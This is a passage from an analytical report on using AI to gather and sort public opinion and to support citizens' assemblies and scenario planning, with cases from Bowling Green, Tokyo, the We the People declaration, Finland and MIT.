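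The local press is not fully independent of the project. Warren County lists the *Bowling Green Daily News* as a collaborator, and someone from the newspaper served in the storytelling group. The newspaper's vote counts may still be right, and anyone can check them against the public data. But Jigsaw has since taken its approach to a national project, and officials elsewhere who read about Bowling Green's success should know how much of the evidence comes from people who helped run the project there.

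### Whether shared votes amount to consensus

Gorman told Google Cloud that well over half the ideas had an agreement rate above 80 per cent. In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) argues that results like this are "illusions of consensus". Polis treats consensus as a pattern in votes on separate statements, whereas in older accounts people reach it by talking to one another. Connor adds that opinions depend on people's circumstances and relationships, which a website hides when it shows anonymous statements one at a time.

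Connor quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam. His group tried Polis once and stopped using it because it reported consensus among statements that had no real connection. Connor's study relies on public talks, press coverage and published data, and nobody from the Computational Democracy Project answered requests for contact. The study does not measure how common this complaint is among users.

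The criticism fits Bowling Green in one important way. Residents were able to support affordable homes, protected farmland, less sprawl and fewer large apartment blocks all at once because nobody asked them to choose. BG 2050 found that support for paths and trails was more mixed when a project needed a major tax increase or took space from cars.

Calling the result an illusion goes too far, though. If most voters in every group want more sidewalks, that is useful information even if they have never discussed it, and officials would not learn it from eight people at a public meeting. The project also had both mass participation and deliberation, but different people did each. Thousands of residents voted, and the organisers left the discussion to about a hundred local leaders, who met monthly in volunteer groups and compared the public's ideas with their own.

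A county could bring the two closer by giving the results to a citizens' assembly. Its members could hear the arguments before deciding between homes and farmland, and they would be less likely than business and civic leaders to put regional branding first. Warren County will have a chance to try this, because its ninth initiative calls for plans in five-year cycles and more public consultations in which AI sorts the opinions.

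### Tokyo's broad listening

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government published its 2050 Tokyo Strategy in March 2025, the same month that Bowling Green's consultation closed. AI had grouped about 27,000 opinions for the strategy. In Japan this approach is called "broad listening", in contrast to broadcasting, in which one speaker reaches many people. Takahiro Anno, an engineer and novelist, used it in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. He finished fifth and then became an adviser to the city's digital agency.

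Broad listening works on free text, such as comments that people send in or post online. A language model splits each comment into separate opinions. Other software turns each opinion into a vector and groups opinions whose vectors are close together. The language model then names and summarizes each group.

Taking part by writing comments is easier than using Polis, because people can explain what they want in their own words and don't have to judge other people's statements. But comments don't measure agreement. If 600 comments call for more childcare, officials know that the subject came up often, but not how many residents would support or oppose the proposals, or whether a campaign group sent half of the comments. Bowling Green's count of 330 ideas for entertainment has the same weakness, but officials there could check it against the votes.

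Tokyo also received far fewer contributions for its size. It has around 14 million residents, so 27,000 opinions is about one for every 500 people, compared with one idea for every 38 in Warren County. The lower rate matters little for finding problems that officials had overlooked, since a single good comment can reveal one, but it matters much more if the city presents the opinions as what Tokyo's residents want.

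The figure of 27,000 measures how much material the AI sorted, not how officials used it. Looking for matches between the opinions and the strategy would reveal even less than in Bowling Green, because a strategy for a whole metropolis covers so many subjects that almost any common request will match something in it. Convincing evidence would be a draft written before officials read the opinions, along with the final text and a record of which comments led to each change.

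## A national declaration of ideals drafted by AI

In Bowling Green and Tokyo, AI sorted opinions and people wrote the plans. We the People, a project for the 250th anniversary of the United States, also had AI write statements of the country's ideals, which participants then voted on. The pollster Scott Rasmussen presented the resulting declaration of 27 ideals to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia on April 23, 2026. His Napolitan Institute, a non-profit that aims to amplify public opinion, ran the project with Jigsaw, which had earlier supplied the AI in Bowling Green.

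The declaration is only part of a vision, because it lists values without describing a future in which people live by them. Bowling Green's plan has a similar but much shorter list.

### From 1.6 million words to 27 sentences

The participants were 2,409 Americans, including at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. A recruitment firm chose them to match the population in sex, age, race and political affiliation, and paid them, according to a news report republished as Power 107's *AI polling*. They answered online over about five weeks in September and October 2025. Schirch and Goldberg (2026), in *Visualizing "We the People*, describe three rounds (Goldberg works at Jigsaw):

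1. Participants wrote about what freedom and equality meant to them, and an AI asked each person follow-up questions.
2. AI sorted the answers into a map of opinions, and participants explored it and responded to one another's views.
3. AI wrote statements meant to express what most of the group agreed on, and participants voted on them.

The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports a total of 2,700 hours and more than 1.6 million words. That is a little over an hour and about 660 words per person, far more than an ordinary poll collects.

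Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* set out plans for further conversations on urgent issues and on where the country is headed, with a final declaration in July 2026. The April text came only from the conversation on freedom and equality. On July 3, Strom's sympathetic column *America at 250* (2026) still described the project as five people from every district working out shared principles. It is unclear whether a separate July declaration followed. The conversation about the country's direction would have been the closest to a vision.

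### Which sentences AI wrote

At least two of the 27 ideals are borrowed. One is a lightly modernised line from the Declaration of Independence, and another adapts Martin Luther King's hope that people will be judged by their character, not their skin colour. Power 107 identifies two others as AI-generated. One is that "the law should apply to everyone in the same way", and the other is that equality means the same opportunity to succeed through one's own efforts, without a guarantee of the same results.

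It is harder to find out who edited the list. Power 107 says only that the AI worked "with oversight". Schirch and Goldberg write that people checked the AI's topics but do not say who checked the statements. They also count 26 statements instead of 27. The organisers could clear this up by publishing each statement with its first draft, the edits and the editors' names.

The borrowed sentences also make the vote harder to interpret, because people may approve of a familiar line out of respect for its author. In Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026), Rasmussen writes that participants reacted to historic statements about freedom and equality, and that the founders' beliefs appear throughout the conversation. If participants read those statements before writing their own answers, that may explain some of the resemblance between their answers and the founders' beliefs.

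The AI's method of choosing statements matters even more. Jigsaw's guide to its published code describes how Google's Gemini model writes possible statements and a "simulated jury" ranks them. The jury is a model that predicts, from what participants have written, how many would agree with each statement. Jigsaw had not yet released the code for We the People itself when it wrote the guide, so the project's settings may have differed.

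If the project did work this way, the selection partly explains the high agreement. Suppose the AI wrote 300 statements, the jury kept the 40 it expected to be most popular, and participants approved 27 of those. The list would look like a national consensus even if Americans were split on most of the other 260. Readers would need to know how many statements the AI wrote, how many went to a vote, and how many failed to judge how united the participants were.

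The same code scores participants' quotes for reasoning, personal stories and curiosity, and by default the project's interactive report shows the highest-scoring quotes first. A furious one-line answer would therefore appear far down the list. Schirch and Goldberg say that readers can open any participant's quotes, which guards against cherry-picking, but only for readers who look beyond the quotes shown first.

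### How participants rated it

Ninety-four per cent of participants felt that the conversation represented their views, and 97 per cent were interested in taking part again. In *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025), Green said that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 to 68 per cent.

That is a large rise for about an hour's work, but none of these accounts mentions a comparison group. People may feel more heard after anyone asks them thoughtful questions, or after reading what strangers have written, and neither requires AI to draft a declaration. When the same question was asked again at the end, participants may also have guessed what the organisers hoped to find. The number who dropped out also matters, because people who felt ignored were probably the least likely to finish three rounds.

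A better test would randomly assign participants to three groups. One would go through the whole process, one would write their answers and read a random selection of other people's, and one would take an ordinary poll. If the first two groups felt equally heard, the AI-written statements would not be the reason people felt heard.

Jigsaw describes the 94 per cent figure as a rating of the summary of the conversation. The Napolitan Institute published the figure in November 2025, five months before the declaration came out, so it is not a rating of the declaration either.

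### Approval in two thirds of the districts

Rasmussen writes that a statement needed approval from "the representatives of at least two-thirds" of the districts, or 290 of 435. The article does not explain how a district's five representatives approve a statement. The obvious method is a majority vote, which would make the rule much weaker than it sounds.

Suppose 60 per cent of people in every district agree with a statement, and each district's five participants are a random sample. The chance that at least three of the five agree is:

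(10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²) + (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The statement would win about 297 districts on average, seven more than it needs. Luck would move the number up or down, but the statement would pass nearly four times in five. "Two thirds of the districts" can therefore mean three fifths of the people. Stricter ways of counting would have required much more support:

| A district approves if | National support needed to win two thirds of districts |
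|---|---|
| At least three of its five participants agree | About 59% |
| At least four agree | About 77% |
| All five agree | About 92% |

According to Power 107, Rasmussen said the sentence adapted from King was the only ideal that no district opposed, which suggests that the organisers counted majorities. Under the two stricter rules, an ideal could have won every district only if almost every participant in the country agreed with it. A statement with 95 per cent support would win every district about 60 per cent of the time under majority counting.

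The weakness of the rule probably did not affect most of the list. According to the project's website, as quoted by Power 107, most of the statements had more than 80 per cent agreement, and a statement with 80 per cent support would win about 410 districts. Some of the others may have had less support. Napolitan News Service's *A Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) reserves the full results for members and refers other readers to the institute's website. The national percentage for each statement, broken down by party and race, would be more informative than the district count, because 2,409 people are a good sample of the country but five are far too few to represent a district.

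The rule protects regions, since a few big states cannot pass a statement on their own, but it does little for a minority spread across the country. If 20 per cent of people in every district reject a statement, they would by chance form a majority among the participants in about 25 districts, and they would need 146 to block it. On a proportional list of 27 statements, any 90 or so like-minded participants would have a claim to one. Rasmussen describes the United States as "a 10-10-80 nation", with people at both ends who reject its founding ideals. If each end is a tenth of the population, it would get two or three of the 27 places.

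There is a good reason to leave those people out of a declaration of shared ideals. But a declaration that omits them cannot also be the "living, breathing portrait of Americans' beliefs" that Jigsaw says the conversations will produce.

### The same agreement without AI

Pollsters have found similar agreement by asking ordinary questions. Siena College Research Institute's *Americans Share The Same Values* (2021) scored 6,077 people on equality, liberty and progress. The average scores for the left, the right and the centre were all between 76 and 85 out of 100. The institute's *The American Values Study* (2021) found that the same people disagreed about guns, abortion and immigration. In a poll by Ipsos (2026), 83 per cent said that believing in freedom, justice and equality was important to being an American.

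The Napolitan Institute's own polls suggest that such agreement is less stable than it looks. In December 2025, 82 per cent of respondents thought it fair to say that America was founded on freedom, equality and self-governance (Napolitan News Service, 2025). By March 2026, the figure had fallen to 72 per cent (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The question is about history and one poll can be an outlier, but the March poll came out only a month before the declaration.

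AI made it possible to ask 2,409 people to explain themselves at length and then sort the answers. Discovering that Americans like freedom and equality didn't require AI, but a poll cannot show that one person connects freedom with owning a gun and another with being able to afford to leave a bad job. The declaration drops most of that detail, so the participants' own words in the interactive report are more useful than its 27 sentences.

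### Agreement won by vague wording

After Rasmussen read out the ideals in Philadelphia, a woman in the audience called them "very general, feel-good kinds of claims". She asked how the same people would line up on gun control, immigration and the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Rasmussen answered that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found, which did not address her question.

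Two people can vote for the ideal that the law should apply to everyone in the same way and then cite it against each other. One may believe that prosecutors treated the January 6 rioters too harshly, and the other that the president was wrong to pardon them. Similarly, some people take the sentence from King to mean that universities must ignore race when they admit students, and others take it to mean that the country still has to undo the effects of discrimination.

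The AI's sentence on equality is more specific, since it rules out guaranteeing the same results. But it leaves open whether people have the same opportunities now. In PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250*, 49 per cent of Americans agreed that people who work hard still get ahead, and 50 per cent disagreed. Depending on which view they hold, readers can take the sentence as praise for the country as it is or as a demand for change.

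Connor warns that language models produce "widely acceptable, generic statements" that draw attention away from conflicts over material things. The quoted ideals fit that description, but so does the poll question about freedom, justice and equality, which a person presumably wrote. Vague wording comes from searching for something nearly everyone will accept, and AI only speeds up that search.

More specific questions reveal disagreements that a vote on freedom and equality in general terms does not. The Ipsos poll that found 83 per cent support for freedom, justice and equality also found that 38 per cent said holding Christian beliefs was important to being an American, and 36 per cent said the same of being born in the country. Another poll, reported by the news site Spotlight PA (2026), found Americans sharply divided over how central it is to welcome diverse perspectives.

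General wording can still be valuable. Slaveholders signed the Declaration of Independence, but its promise of equality was worded broadly enough that later generations could use it against slavery and segregation.

Schirch and Goldberg also argue for publicising agreement. They cite research in which Democrats and Republicans thought, on average, that 55 per cent of the other side held extreme views, when the real figure was about 30 per cent. People who make that mistake would learn something true from the declaration. However, to show that the project narrows this gap, Schirch and Goldberg report that three quarters of participants said they understood other views better. Asking people to estimate the other side's opinions before and after would have tested the claim directly.

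Unlike a list of ideals, the 1776 text also showed readers what its ideals were meant to rule out. It set out more than two dozen grievances against the king, such as taxing the colonists without their consent. We the People could have asked participants where the country falls short of each ideal today. They would probably have had plenty to say. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 86 per cent of voters supported the founding principles, but only 31 per cent thought the country practised them well.

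Americans disagree about how well the country lives up to its founding ideals. In a UMass Amherst poll, 80 per cent of Republicans said the country has achieved them, while Democrats were more divided. Only 42 per cent of Black respondents thought the ideals of the Declaration still guide the nation in meaningful ways, compared with 63 per cent of white respondents. AI could use what participants wrote to draft specific cases, such as a pardon or a university's admissions policy, and ask them which ones break an ideal they have just approved. If 90 per cent support the ideal but those same people split evenly on the case, the declaration should print both numbers.

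## Trials of AI inside citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly lasts much longer than the online exercise behind We the People, so its organisers can use AI at many more points. Sammy McKinney, a Cambridge researcher who also works with DemocracyNext, has listed eleven possible uses.

| Stage | Possible uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sorting the public's views on what the assembly should discuss |
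| Learning | Simplifying and summarising briefing material; helping members think of questions for experts; answering members' own questions on demand |
| Deliberation | Facilitating discussion; measuring its quality; playing devil's advocate; combining the results of several groups; writing statements that most members could accept |
| Follow-up | Explaining the results to the public |
| Throughout | Translating |

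McKinney judges each use of AI by six criteria. Four concern democracy: whether the use includes people equally, leaves them in control, helps them reach considered judgements, and lets them understand the process. The other two are cost and the ability to involve more people.

AI directly affects the wording of an assembly's result when it combines the results of groups or writes statements, and indirectly when it helps with questions, because members base their recommendations partly on the experts' answers. McKinney sees a need for help with combining results. The organisers of the Global Assembly, a worldwide assembly on climate change, had no way to bring together the findings of its many local meetings. But a model's work is harder to follow than that of staff combining notes on a whiteboard, where members can watch and object. Kelly McBride, one of four practitioners McKinney interviewed,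 asked "at what point does the AI become a participant?" McKinney answers that members must debate anything a model writes before they accept it.

### The Finnish energy assembly

*Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* ("AI as a support for public deliberation"; Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of several of these uses in a real assembly. In January and February 2025, 54 people met for six days, two online and four in Helsinki, to advise two ministries on household energy use. Unlike members of the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, they heard from experts. The organisers had invited 8,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 186 volunteered. Only 8 per cent of the final group had no more than basic schooling, compared with 25 per cent of the population.

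The organisers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and tried different ways of preparing questions for the experts. At the first meeting, small groups wrote as many questions as they liked, and ChatGPT reduced them all to nine. At the second, each group chose its own questions without AI. At the third, ChatGPT reduced the whole assembly's questions on energy poverty to nine, and each group's questions on energy advice to two. Group members could decide which of those two to ask first but could not edit them.

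| Members' average rating of the questions (0–10) | First meeting, with AI | Second meeting, without AI | Third meeting, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Clear | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Varied | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| General instead of detailed | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

Members found ChatGPT's first questions more useful than their own, and its later ones less useful. Jäske and colleagues suggest that broad questions suited an introduction to the energy system but not the narrower topics that followed, and that novelty may have helped at first. The ban on editing probably mattered too, since small-group moderators reported that members wanted to rework the questions. In written comments, several members called the third meeting's questions too general, yet on average members rated them slightly less general than their own. Some who complained may really have been annoyed that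 their own question had disappeared.

The organisers noticed that ChatGPT's first set of questions left out those that began with "why" and those that challenged the experts' main message, such as whether Finland has to take part in the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. After the meeting at which members wrote their own questions, experts told the organisers that they had been in a difficult position. On energy advice, ChatGPT gave nearly every group the same questions. The moderators' rating for variety fell from 7.9 at the first meeting to 2.6 at the third.

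McKinney had hoped that AI would help members challenge experts, but here it made the experts' job easier. The organisers' instructions may explain part of this. For the sets of nine, they told the model to base its questions on the main recurring themes, so a challenge from a single group was unlikely to be included. A town could instead ask the model for the hardest questions. Jäske and colleagues recommend trying something similar, using AI to help small groups develop questions that challenge the experts.

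ChatGPT did more of the work on the first part of the assembly's two-part statement than on the second. The first part covered what every Finn should understand about the energy system. Members drafted 27 facts, and ChatGPT reduced them to at most ten. Groups checked and rewrote these, and the assembly voted for the final eight. A later fact-check found one thing to correct. For the second part, members drafted more than 120 recommendations, which ChatGPT only sorted under headings. Members merged and rewrote them, voted on each one, and kept 22. They approved the whole statement unanimously.

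The statement's introduction credits members with all the writing and mentions AI only for condensing the questions and grouping the draft facts and recommendations. It omits that ChatGPT also condensed the facts from 27 to ten. The omission is small, since members reworked the facts afterwards, but cutting a list that much strongly influences which facts an assembly discusses. Comparing ChatGPT's list with the final eight facts would show how much of its wording survived.

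At the end, members rated the usefulness of AI at 6.7 out of 10, close to the 6.9 they had given after the first meeting. They were also less afraid of AI than before the assembly. When asked whether assemblies should use it more or less, they stayed near the middle of the scale. These ratings measure how members felt about AI, but they can't establish whether it improved the statement because there was no similar assembly without AI. The organisers explained their use of AI at the first meeting, after members had signed up, so the trial is a poor guide to whether AI would put people off joining, as it did in the German survey that Sharoff describes.

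### A randomised experiment with students

Researchers from the same university ran an experiment in spring 2026 that includes the missing comparison. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes how about 400 university students deliberated about the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied whether students had AI help in learning about the topic and whether AI helped bring their different views together, so some students had both kinds of help, some had one, and some had neither.

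Surveys before and after the discussions measured changes in knowledge, attitudes and trust. The students also rated the quality of the discussion and of its outcome. The conference abstract describes this design but gives no results.

The design could separate effects that the energy assembly would have mixed together. For example, AI might help people learn but leave them less satisfied with the text that combines their views. A town could then use AI for the briefing pack but not for the drafting. The topic may complicate the results, because students who have just struggled with a clumsy AI tool may turn against AI in universities for that reason alone. The sample is also less informative than 400 separate people would be, because members of a group influence one another. With eight people per group, there would be 50 groups, or about a dozen for each version of the experiment.

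### Finding ideas that an assembly dropped

A model can also analyse the record of an assembly without writing any of its recommendations. For *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara organised a three-day assembly of 19 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on making the campus more sustainable. Everyone wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed the 16 that had at least 80 per cent support.

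Afterwards, the researchers looked for good ideas that had been lost along the way:

1. Software turned the recordings into transcripts containing about 6,300 turns of speech.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, picked out 488 suggestions.
3. Other software turned the suggestions and recommendations into vectors, and the researchers took the 100 suggestions that were least similar to any recommendation.
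4. They classed 54 of the 100 as concrete proposals.
5. From those 54, they chose by hand 13 that were practical and clearly different from the existing recommendations.

Nineteen people can easily discuss 13 ideas before a final vote without rereading 6,300 turns of speech. But the researchers, rather than the students, decided that these ideas deserved another look, and could not establish why the students had dropped them. The students may have forgotten some in the rush to draft and rejected others without saying so. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest building a tool that reminds members of such ideas during the assembly. Members could then vote on whether each idea had been worth recovering, which would also test the method.

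The method probably misses some dissent. Vectors mostly reflect a text's subject, so "build a solar farm" and "do not build a solar farm" would have similar vectors. If the students had recommended a solar farm, an objection to it probably wouldn't appear among the 100 least similar suggestions.

The researchers also used the model to collect, in order, everything a student had said about a given recommendation. On the second day, one student supported a call for MIT to sell its fossil fuel investments. On the third, an expert explained that these were a tiny part of the university's endowment, and the student switched to neutral. Six others withdrew their support, and the recommendation failed after passing the earlier vote. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, this student still strongly favoured the idea in principle, but officials who saw only the 16 successful recommendations might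 have concluded that the students did not care about the issue.

That kind of record could be especially useful to an assembly drafting a vision. Doubts about whether a measure will work are a good reason to drop the measure, but not necessarily to drop the value behind it. If the record showed that support had fallen because of such doubts, the assembly could decide to keep the value in its vision.

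Recording every conversation has drawbacks, though. Jäske and colleagues warn that people may speak less freely if they know software will analyse what they say. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had to keep the full transcripts private to protect the students, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the model's work.

### Decisions linked to recorded voices

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues used recordings to help people accept decisions they had opposed, an acceptance political scientists call "losers' consent". An AI interviewed people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on three workplace policies, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. A model then predicted each person's support for the policies, and the predictions determined where interviewees appeared on an interactive map. Other people could click on an interviewee to hear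 a recording of them describing their experiences.

The 181 participants were paid online workers in the United States who never met, so the experiment was not an assembly. One group did only the interview, one saw only the map, one did both and one did neither, with 42 to 48 people in each group. Everyone voted on three proposals, and each time the researchers told them that the decision had gone against them.

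Seeing the map raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is a large effect. They also said they understood the decision better and had learned more about the topics. There was weaker evidence that they were more willing to abide by the decision, and their opinions on the policies did not detectably change.

However, the effect on trust was much smaller among people who had done the interview, at about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and therefore minded losing more. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. Members of a citizens' assembly have all spoken, often for days, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to how they would react.

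The experiment also shows how an authority could misuse such a map. To make each defeat believable, the researchers chose which interviewees to display. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while opponents saw one that mostly supported it. Although this selection of real interviewees created a false majority, people trusted the decision more after seeing the map. A town that publishes recordings alongside its vision should therefore let outsiders check how it chose them.

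### Whether AI weakens the skills that assemblies build

These trials mostly judge AI by whether it improves an assembly's results or makes people happier with them. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies also let people practise the skills democracy needs. They list seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They call these skills muscles because they grow with exercise and weaken without it.

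They judge a tool by David Krakauer's test, which asks whether people can still do a task once the tool is gone. People who have trained with an abacus keep their skill at arithmetic without one, so the abacus is "complementary". A tool that leaves people less able is "competitive". On this view, members lose almost nothing when AI handles translation and transcription. They lose some practice when it writes a first summary for them to rework, which may be acceptable. But if a model works out what the group thinks, members lose the part of the process that makes it deliberation.

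One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that grouping ideas into themes, which can look like clerical work, "is the heart of the process". But the moderators in Finland thought that ChatGPT had grouped the recommendations well and made them easier to combine. Both views could be right, since the Finnish members still had to argue over which recommendations to merge and how to word them.

Of the seven skills, imagination is the most relevant to drafting visions. Chwalisz and colleagues would rather have a model find places that have already tried something similar, or ask members questions about what they have overlooked. They object to asking the model what the future could look like and then discussing its answer. They admit that even a tool for finding examples can give people a ready-made future if it selects too narrowly.

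The evidence that AI weakens these skills is limited, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established that it does. They cite a 2026 study in which people who used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading tasks then did worse without it. Most of the research they draw on concerns individuals, and a reading test is very different from a discussion in which forty people have to compromise. Chwalisz and colleagues say researchers still need to develop ways to measure the seven skills. Members of the Finnish assembly improved significantly on four of ten factual questions about energy, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether AI helped or hindered their learning.

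The paper presents software from the company Dembrane as a good example. Members of a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages, and the software gave each of them a daily summary in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. This is a sensible use, but Jorim Theuns, who co-wrote the paper, also runs Dembrane, so an independent team should test whether the software strengthens anyone's skills.

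The claim about society as a whole is weaker than the one about members. Organisations have run just over 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. If each had 100 members, about 100,000 people have taken part, too few to change how whole countries argue. Chwalisz and colleagues hope that many more assemblies will follow, in workplaces, schools and government. For a single town, the stronger reason to let members do the hard parts is that they can then explain the vision to their neighbours and defend it when the council wants to change it.

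Supporters of AI can reply that assemblies are always short of time, and that tools that take over routine work leave more time for discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that this can happen, just as a calculator replaces mental arithmetic but makes harder mathematics possible. The Finnish trial only partly supports this argument. Moderators said that AI had saved time on some tasks but were unsure what else it had added, and correcting the condensed facts took longer than the organisers had planned. Discussion would also benefit only if organisers used the saved time for it, and a council with a tight budget may instead shorten the assembly by a day.

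One Finnish moderator wondered whether members would take less care over their writing if they thought of it as raw material for AI. No member reported doing this, but organisers could test for it by comparing drafts from groups that expect AI to rewrite their text with drafts from groups that don't.

In Japan, assembly members have used an app called Cartographer after hearing from experts. It asks each member what they think and what they do not yet understand, and the small group looks at everyone's answers before its discussion. One of its developers, Shutaro Aoyama, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which software composes a coherent opinion and hands it back to people as if it were their own. *Agora* (2026) is about teaching people to find consensus by letting them practise with AI personas grounded in human voices.

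### Recording what members said or writing for them

An assembly can reduce many of these risks by using AI to find and organise what members have said and having members write the text themselves. Anyone can check a retrieved remark against the recording, but a sentence written by AI doesn't come from any single speaker.

The Finnish trial offers some support for this division of work. Members were least satisfied at the meeting where ChatGPT wrote questions that they could not edit. The ratings of the statement offer less clear support. Moderators found the recommendations, which ChatGPT had only sorted, more useful than the facts it had condensed (7.9 to 6.7), but members preferred the facts (7.0 to 5.8). Jäske and colleagues caution against comparing these meetings because the tasks differed.

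Finding and organising remarks also involves choices. In the MIT assembly, the researchers used a model to identify suggestions, and had to revise its instructions because its first results included questions and stray comments such as "Let's screenshot that". A model could just as easily leave out a hope that someone expressed as a story or a joke. Members should therefore be able to search the transcripts themselves and add anything the model missed.

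Suppose forty members spend two weekends on a vision for their town. On the first, they write down their hopes before seeing any AI output, and a model sorts these under headings without changing the words. The members then write a draft. Between the weekends, the model searches the transcripts for ideas that the draft leaves out, and a facilitator picks a dozen. The members begin the second weekend by deciding which of these to add. If one idea is a night bus, the person who first mentioned it is there to explain who needs it.

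## Scenarios written with AI and citizens simulated by AI

When a model retrieves a remark from an assembly's transcript, the speaker can explain what they meant, but nobody can do so for a scenario written by AI or a simulated citizen's opinion. Foresight teams already use AI routinely for scenarios. Researchers have also begun to simulate whole groups of citizens, with much less encouraging results.

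### How a scenario workshop runs, and what AI replaces

The oil company Shell made scenarios famous in the early 1970s. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a simplified version of Shell's exercise, set in 1972, to illustrate the two-axis method, which British civil servants also use. One axis is whether the oil producers' cartel acts together, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. The planners write a story leading to each of the four resulting futures and ask what the company would need to do in that future.

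| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **United cartel** | What planners expected at the time | The cartel imposes an embargo and oil runs short |
| **Divided cartel** | The economy keeps growing | War, but no joint embargo |

A good scenario is plausible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the group expects. It doesn't have to be likely. When the 1973 oil embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a similar disruption. However, Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether scenarios correct planners' biases.

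AI can help at any stage of such a workshop, but it changes the writing most. Traditionally, participants choose the trends and experts write the stories afterwards. A language model can write them within minutes. George Shinkle, who teaches management in Sydney, says in UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* that a two-day offsite can now start with a 20-minute AI conversation. Having a model write the stories saves the experts' time, but a group that used to write its own loses the arguments about how one event would lead to another.

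Using AI to develop scenarios was already common by mid-2025. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, two thirds of whom used AI somewhere in their work. UNSW Business School reports that 63 per cent used it to develop scenarios. If that figure covers only those who use AI, it is about four in ten of all respondents.

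The experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) came from the networks of three organisations that promote foresight, so ordinary planning departments may use AI less than they do. Ninety-three per cent of private-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with only 53 per cent in the public sector, where officials write most visions for towns and regions.

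### Who owns a story that ChatGPT wrote

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested whether people feel that an AI-written scenario is theirs. They worked with ten managers of a municipal energy and environment company in Borås, Sweden, who spent a day on the future of recycling. The managers had a grid of seven themes, such as product design and energy supply, with two or three possible directions for each. They split into two groups, and each group picked one direction per theme. A facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT while the managers listened to a talk. The groups then discussed the resulting scenarios and helped revise them.

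Six managers answered a survey in the following weeks. They tended to agree that creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it and that ChatGPT had added value. They were closer to neutral on whether the method was clear.

This suggests that people can feel they own a story if they choose its premises, even if they are out of the room when it is written. But six answers are very few, and the survey item began "By actively creating a scenario", as if it were settled that the managers had created one. The study also did not compare these scenarios with ones an expert had written from the same choices. Even a real feeling of ownership would not meet the standard in the argument from authorship, which is that people worked out the values in the text and could change them.

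Persson and colleagues also wanted to know whether people favour their own creations. They found it reassuring that only three of the six respondents thought their own group's scenario captured the future best. However, respondents chose from four scenarios, including two that the researchers had prepared, so people choosing at random would pick their own a quarter of the time. Six respondents are too few to show favouritism or rule it out.

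The two stories were similar in style, partly because of ChatGPT and partly because the groups had chosen the same direction for four of the seven themes, although the grid allowed 288 combinations.

The most useful moment may have come when ChatGPT presented at least one trend as good news that some managers considered bad, and they started to discuss why. If they had only skimmed the text, its positive framing would have stayed in the scenario. Persson and colleagues admit that they have largely replaced the scenario expert with ChatGPT, whose writing process is also opaque.

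### What people do with the tool

In *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025) studied innovation managers who used ChatGPT to imagine the future. Some delegated the whole task, some looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and others asked for information to support their own thinking. Whether ChatGPT challenged or reinforced the managers' assumptions depended on how they used it.

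Confirmation is probably the hardest of these habits to spot in a town's planning. If an official who already wants a convention centre asks a model for a future in which tourism thrives, the model will probably include a convention centre, which then looks like independent support for the idea. Full delegation is easy to spot because the official can't explain the scenario.

The person who types the request also gains influence. *Envisioning the future through AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) reports a related experiment with people working on healthcare innovation, in which ChatGPT affected both the stories and the balance of power in scenario building. A town could limit the typist's influence by showing the instructions on a screen and letting the group change them. *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, 2026) argues that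 managers can undermine innovation by using AI too little as well as too much, so avoiding it altogether isn't necessarily safer.

Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) report a much larger set of trials in *The Time Machine*. They built a tool for people with no experience of scenario planning. A group enters a guess about the future and picks up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards. GPT-4 then writes a story and lists the main challenges in it. In six trials, 222 people produced 198 scenarios and answered two yes-or-no questions about each.

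| Topic | People | Scenario started a debate | Scenario added new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education services | 25 | 47% | 52% |
| Managing natural resources | 15 | 94% | 71% |
| Inequality | 23 | 73% | 50% |
| The healthcare system | 87 | 84% | 79% |
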